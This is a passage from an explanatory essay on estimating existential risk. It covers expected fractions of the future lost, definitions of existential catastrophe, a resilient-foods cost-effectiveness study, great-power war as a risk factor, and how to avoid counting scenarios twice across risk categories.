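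These results also depend on whether Ord's 10% already allowed for people regaining control. The table assumes that it did not. If he expected people to regain control after half of all takeovers, t would be 19.6%, and the risk would be 10% at a q_t of 0.5. Assuming that every takeover is permanent would then raise the risk to 19.8%.

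## Counting partial and indirect damage

The calculations so far treat recovery as a yes-or-no question, but survivors could regain modern technology and still end up with crueller governments, weaker institutions or a lower chance of surviving the next engineered pandemic. If q is the only measure, this counts as a full recovery, even though the future is worse than it would have been without the catastrophe.

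### From a chance to a fraction

The fraction of the future lost, f, is the share of the future's expected value that a catastrophe removes. Expected value is the value of each possible future weighted by its probability. Suppose the future is worth 100 units. A catastrophe that is certain to make it 10% worse leaves 90 units. A catastrophe with a 10% chance of destroying everything and a 90% chance of doing no lasting harm also leaves 90 units on average. The two count the same in expectation, so f can replace q in the formula:

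r = e + c × f

Here r is an expected loss, no longer the probability of an event. The next table shows f for a collapse, calculated from invented numbers.

| Outcome after a collapse | Probability | Share of the future lost | Contribution to f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity never recovers | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| It recovers with worse values or institutions | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| It recovers with prospects like today's | 50% | 0% | 0% |
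| It recovers and is more careful | 10% | −10% | −1% |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **15%** |

In this example, q is 10% and f is 15%. With the values of e and c derived from Ord's nuclear estimate, the expected loss is 0.125% instead of 0.1%. If the worse recovery meant losing half the future instead of a fifth, f would be 24% and the expected loss would be 0.17%. The calculator's 0.56 for a fall to a preindustrial state is also a value of f, not of q.

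Partial losses can also follow disasters that cause no collapse, and these need a term of their own:

r = e + (c × f) + (d × g)

where d is the chance of a disaster that causes neither extinction nor collapse, and g is the average share of the future that it removes. This term can be large because d is often much bigger than c. Ord gave full-scale nuclear war a 5% chance this century, and the split of his figure has 0.55% of that ending in extinction or collapse. The remaining 4.45% consists of wars that industrial civilisation survives. If each of those wars made the future just 2% worse, they would add 0.09 percentage points, almost as much as Ord's whole nuclear estimate. The old ceiling of 0.55% for nuclear war no longer applies, but the loss still can't exceed the 5% chance of war, which is half of Ord's figure for AI.

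### Definitions based on expected value

*Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) proposes defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. The paper offers this as an alternative to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which requires the "permanent and drastic destruction" of the potential for desirable development. Its test case is a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and leaves humanity only a slight chance of escape. This seems like an existential catastrophe, but if people do escape, the loss was not permanent, so it is odd to call it one under Bostrom's definition.

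Under the expected-value definition, the takeover counts as an existential catastrophe when it happens, whatever comes later. Suppose life under the regime is worth nothing and the chance of escape is 10%. The takeover then cuts the expected value of the future from 100 units to 10. If the chance of escape later disappears, the remaining 10 units are lost too, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord count that as another existential catastrophe. If people escape instead, the future is worth 100 units again, a gain they call an "existential eucatastrophe". Adding the two losses as percentages would give 90% + 100% = 190% of the future, so each percentage has to be applied to the value left before that loss.

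Greaves turns the definition into an inequality. In simplified notation, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

V − V(C) > α × (V − V(X))

where V is the expected value of the future now, V(C) is its expected value if C happens, and V(X) is its expected value if humanity immediately but painlessly goes extinct. The threshold α is a large fraction. Greaves suggests that 90% or 50% would be reasonable. Dividing both sides by V − V(X) gives f > α, so the definition amounts to a threshold for f.

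That threshold works well for classifying events but badly for adding up risks. With α at 50%, a collapse counts as an existential catastrophe if it removes 51% of the future but not if it removes 49%. If only events that pass the threshold were counted, raising f from 49% to 51% would increase the nuclear row 11-fold, from 0.05% to 0.55%. Multiplying c by f directly avoids this jump.

Greaves also examines definitions based on how things actually turn out. One drawback is that nobody can be sure at the time whether a catastrophe has happened, because even a very secure dictatorship might fall. Another is that these definitions could count helping someone across the road as an existential catastrophe, if its unforeseeable effects led to a permanent dictatorship a century later.

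Definitions based on lost potential depend on what "potential" means. If it means the value of the best future that remains possible, a dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown destroys no potential, since the best future is still possible. Greaves concludes that any workable version has to account for probabilities, which makes it equivalent to a definition based on expected value.

In another of her cases, people discover that a dictatorship has secretly made itself permanent. The discovery makes the future look much worse, but the damage happened when the dictatorship took over. She therefore prefers to measure only what an event causes, not what it reveals. The same distinction matters when estimating f for nuclear war. A world that has a nuclear war probably had hostile great powers and poor institutions beforehand, so some of its bad prospects would have existed without the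 war. Comparing worlds that have a war with worlds that don't would therefore overstate f.

### How much of the future does a bad harvest cost?

*Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) uses fractions of this kind to compare spending on resilient foods with spending on AI safety. Resilient foods are foods people could produce with little or no sunlight, such as mushrooms or protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. An earlier version of the model covered only collapse without recovery. The researchers changed it when they realised that a catastrophe could affect the long-term future in other ways, for example by leading people to build worse values into AI.

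David Denkenberger and Anders Sandberg each chose the inputs for one of two versions of the model, which had the same structure. Denkenberger took the losses from a poll of researchers on global catastrophes. Eight of the 32 people polled replied. Four of them were affiliated with the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which ran the poll and works on resilient foods. The eight also included two of the paper's authors.

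On average, the eight poll respondents thought that a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia would remove 42% of humanity's long-term potential, and that a sudden 10% fall in world food production would remove 13%. Sandberg's averages were 7% and 0.03%. Grilo reads the poll-based version as assuming a 12% loss from the food shortfall, which matches the mean of a long-tailed lognormal curve fitted to that version's published range of 0.03–40%. The difference between 12% and 13% hardly matters, but both are at least 400 times Sandberg's value.

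The next dollar spent on resilient foods did about 400 times as much good as a dollar spent on AI safety in Denkenberger's version, and about 100 times as much in Sandberg's. For the hundred-millionth dollar, the ratios fell to about 6 and 4. The results depend heavily on how little people had already spent on resilient foods, so they don't mean that food shortages are a greater danger than AI. That spending was under $1 million, compared with the $3 billion that Denkenberger and colleagues assumed for AI safety.

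The next table compares the hazards themselves by extending each version's average annual chance to a century, assuming that chance stays constant. Each loss applies to the value left after earlier losses. This extrapolation is not from the paper.

| Hazard and version | Chance per year | Loss each time | Expected loss over a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-scale nuclear war, Denkenberger | 0.6% | 42% | 22% |
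| Full-scale nuclear war, Sandberg | 0.5% | 7% | 3.4% |
| 10% food shortfall, Denkenberger | 3% | 13% | 32% |
| 10% food shortfall, Sandberg | 0.9% | 0.03% | 0.03% |

With Denkenberger's inputs, food shortfalls would remove more than three times as much of the future as AI would on Ord's 10% estimate, but with Sandberg's inputs they would remove only about 1/370 as much. Most of this difference comes from the assumed loss per shortfall. If shortfalls still had a 3% chance of happening each year but each removed only 0.03% of the future, they would remove 0.09% over the century, about a hundredth of Ord's AI figure. At that frequency, each shortfall would have to remove about 3.5% of the future to match AI.

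The smaller loss doesn't reverse the result about spending, because resilient foods would also help after a nuclear war. Denkenberger and colleagues found that the poll-based version favoured AI safety for the next dollar only when they combined three pessimistic inputs, which were a 0.005% loss from a food shortfall, a very low chance of nuclear war, and a small benefit from preparing for nuclear war. Reversing the result in Sandberg's version took five pessimistic inputs.

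The 13% estimate is probably too high. The poll asked for the "reduction in the potential of humanity", which assumes that the effect is harmful. Its example of a 10% shortfall was an eruption like the one that caused the "year without a summer" in 1816. That eruption led to hunger, but the industrial revolution continued, and it is hard to see how it could have removed 13% of humanity's long-term potential. Denkenberger and colleagues compared the 13% with 80,000 Hours' estimate of about 20%, but that estimate was for extreme climate change, a much larger and longer-lasting disaster than a bad harvest.

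A modern food shortfall might be more dangerous because it could start a nuclear war. But if that were the only way it could do lasting harm, 31% of shortfalls would have to end in full-scale nuclear war to produce a 13% loss, since the same eight people put the loss from such a war at 42%. With Sandberg's two values, only about 0.4% would have to. His much lower number also makes sense if long-term harm rises faster than immediate damage, so that a shortfall a tenth as large does far less than a tenth of the harm.

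Critics have also questioned the estimated losses from nuclear war. Grilo considered even Sandberg's 7% too high. A commenter on the 80,000 Hours profile compared two published estimates of the future lost to nuclear war each year, 0.3% and 0.1%, with an expected annual death toll of 0.00136% of the world's population. The losses were 221 and 74 times the death toll, but the commenter expected them to be much smaller. Part of this gap comes from the low estimate of deaths. If full-scale war had a 0.6% chance each year and killed half of humanity, expected deaths would be 0.3% of the population a year. Still, Denkenberger has said his own estimate is lower than the poll's.

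Sandberg's 0.03% is easier to defend than the poll's 13%, but values between them would still matter. If a shortfall had a 3% chance of happening each year and each one meant losing 1% of the future, the expected loss over a century would be about 3%, or 30 times Ord's figure for nuclear war.

### Great-power war as a risk factor

A risk factor raises existential risk by making other hazards more likely or more harmful, and war between great powers is a leading example. Ord left these indirect effects out of his 0.1% estimate for nuclear war, but Wiblin and colleagues report that he thinks great-power war effectively poses more than one percentage point of existential risk over the next century.

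The 0.1% covers only nuclear war that ends humanity's potential by itself. The larger figure covers all the existential risk that would be absent if the great powers never fought, including the risk from wars fought without nuclear weapons and from some disasters that Ord's table places under AI or engineered pandemics.

poppinfresh (2022), in *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor*, reached a similar total of 1–2% before 2100. The essay puts the chance of a serious, direct war between great powers at about 35% over that period, and the chance of a war deadlier than the Second World War at about 10%. Such a war could cause an existential catastrophe directly, through nuclear weapons or something worse that people have yet to invent. It could also leave civilisation too weak to withstand a later disaster.

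Tension might do harm without fighting, by blocking treaties or speeding up the development of dangerous weapons. But it could also help, since frightened governments invest in defences and adopt a wider variety of policies. poppinfresh was too unsure of the overall effect to include it in the model, and expected some of the model's probabilities to change tenfold with more research. The agreement with Ord only weakly supports either number, because the essay builds on his treatment of great-power war as a risk factor.

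In one of Shulman's examples of indirect risk, a nuclear war largely destroys the economies of Russia and the NATO countries, along with the supply chains for advanced computer chips. China then dominates the world while people are developing very powerful AI, which could raise the chance that one dictator's values become permanent. A war might also release secret stocks of biological weapons while disrupting defences against them. MacAskill has similarly said that the most important effect of a nuclear war in the very long run might be on the values of the civilisation that follows.

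Grilo accepted that these effects were relevant but doubted they were large. He said there had been little research on how much it would matter whether a democracy or an autocracy developed powerful AI, or on how likely anyone's values were to become permanent. He also guessed that most of the risk of permanent totalitarianism came from scenarios without a major catastrophe beforehand. If so, studying totalitarianism directly would be more useful than working on nuclear war. He said he would not be surprised if the chance this century of a nuclear war leading to permanent AI-enabled rule was below 1 in 100 million.

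That last number is difficult to justify. Given Ord's 5% chance of a full-scale war, it implies that fewer than one such war in 5 million would lead to permanent AI-enabled rule. The lack of research, which Grilo himself points out, is a reason to be less certain. His argument about priorities is stronger, because it holds even if the indirect risk is substantial. Someone worried about dictatorship may find more effective ways to prevent it than reducing the number of warheads.

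The direction of the effect is uncertain too. Survivors might take future dangers more seriously, or they might accept repressive rule in exchange for food and safety. An estimate of f should average over both possibilities, as in the table of outcomes after a collapse.

### One scenario, several rows

Shulman's example could belong in more than one row of a table like Ord's. If there is a 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century, and 4% of such wars lead to a permanent AI-enabled dictatorship, the whole scenario has a 0.2% chance. The next table uses assumed values of 0.1% for all other nuclear risk and 10% for all other AI risk, and adds the figures, treating the outcomes as mutually exclusive.

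| Where the scenario goes | Nuclear war | AI | Total for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 0.3% | 10% | 10.3% |
| AI | 0.1% | 10.2% | 10.3% |
| Both (wrong) | 0.3% | 10.2% | 10.5% |
| Neither (wrong) | 0.1% | 10% | 10.1% |

Putting the scenario under nuclear war triples that row's estimate but leaves the total at 10.3%. Either choice is acceptable if the author states the rule. The total is too high if the scenario is counted twice and too low if it is left out. In Ord's table, the scenario might belong in neither row, because he includes dystopian scenarios under "other anthropogenic risks".

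The total should rise only if a scenario is missing from every row, or if new evidence makes that scenario more likely. Ord's total probably doesn't need to rise to account for great-power war. He described war's contribution as about a tenth of existential risk, which implies that his 1 in 6 already includes it. He estimated the AI row as the chance of losing control of the future, without limiting it to peaceful centuries. Adding another percentage point or more for war would therefore probably count the same catastrophes twice.

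Denkenberger and colleagues treated food catastrophes and AI catastrophes as independent, but acknowledged that this was unrealistic because a nuclear war could prevent anyone from ever developing advanced AI. If a war destroys 42% of the future partly by raising the risk from AI, that 42% overlaps with a separate estimate for AI.

The benefit of preventing a war also differs from the figure in its row. Suppose the chance of a permanent AI-enabled dictatorship is 4% after a full-scale war and 1% without one. Preventing all full-scale wars would then avoid 5% × (4% − 1%) = 0.15 percentage points of dictatorship risk, not 0.2, because some of those dictatorships would have arisen anyway. Making it impossible to use AI for permanent dictatorship would remove the full 0.2 points. Most of this benefit could be credited to either programme, so adding the two figures would overstate what the programmes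 could achieve together.

Reassigning risk between causes is unlikely on its own to move AI from the top of Ord's ranking. Even if all of great-power war's contribution, about 1.7 percentage points, were moved from AI to nuclear war, AI would still be at 8.3% and nuclear war at 1.8%. The superforecasters' median extinction estimates are much closer, at 0.38% for AI and 0.074% for nuclear war. Moving only 0.16 percentage points from AI to nuclear war would reverse their order without changing the combined risk.
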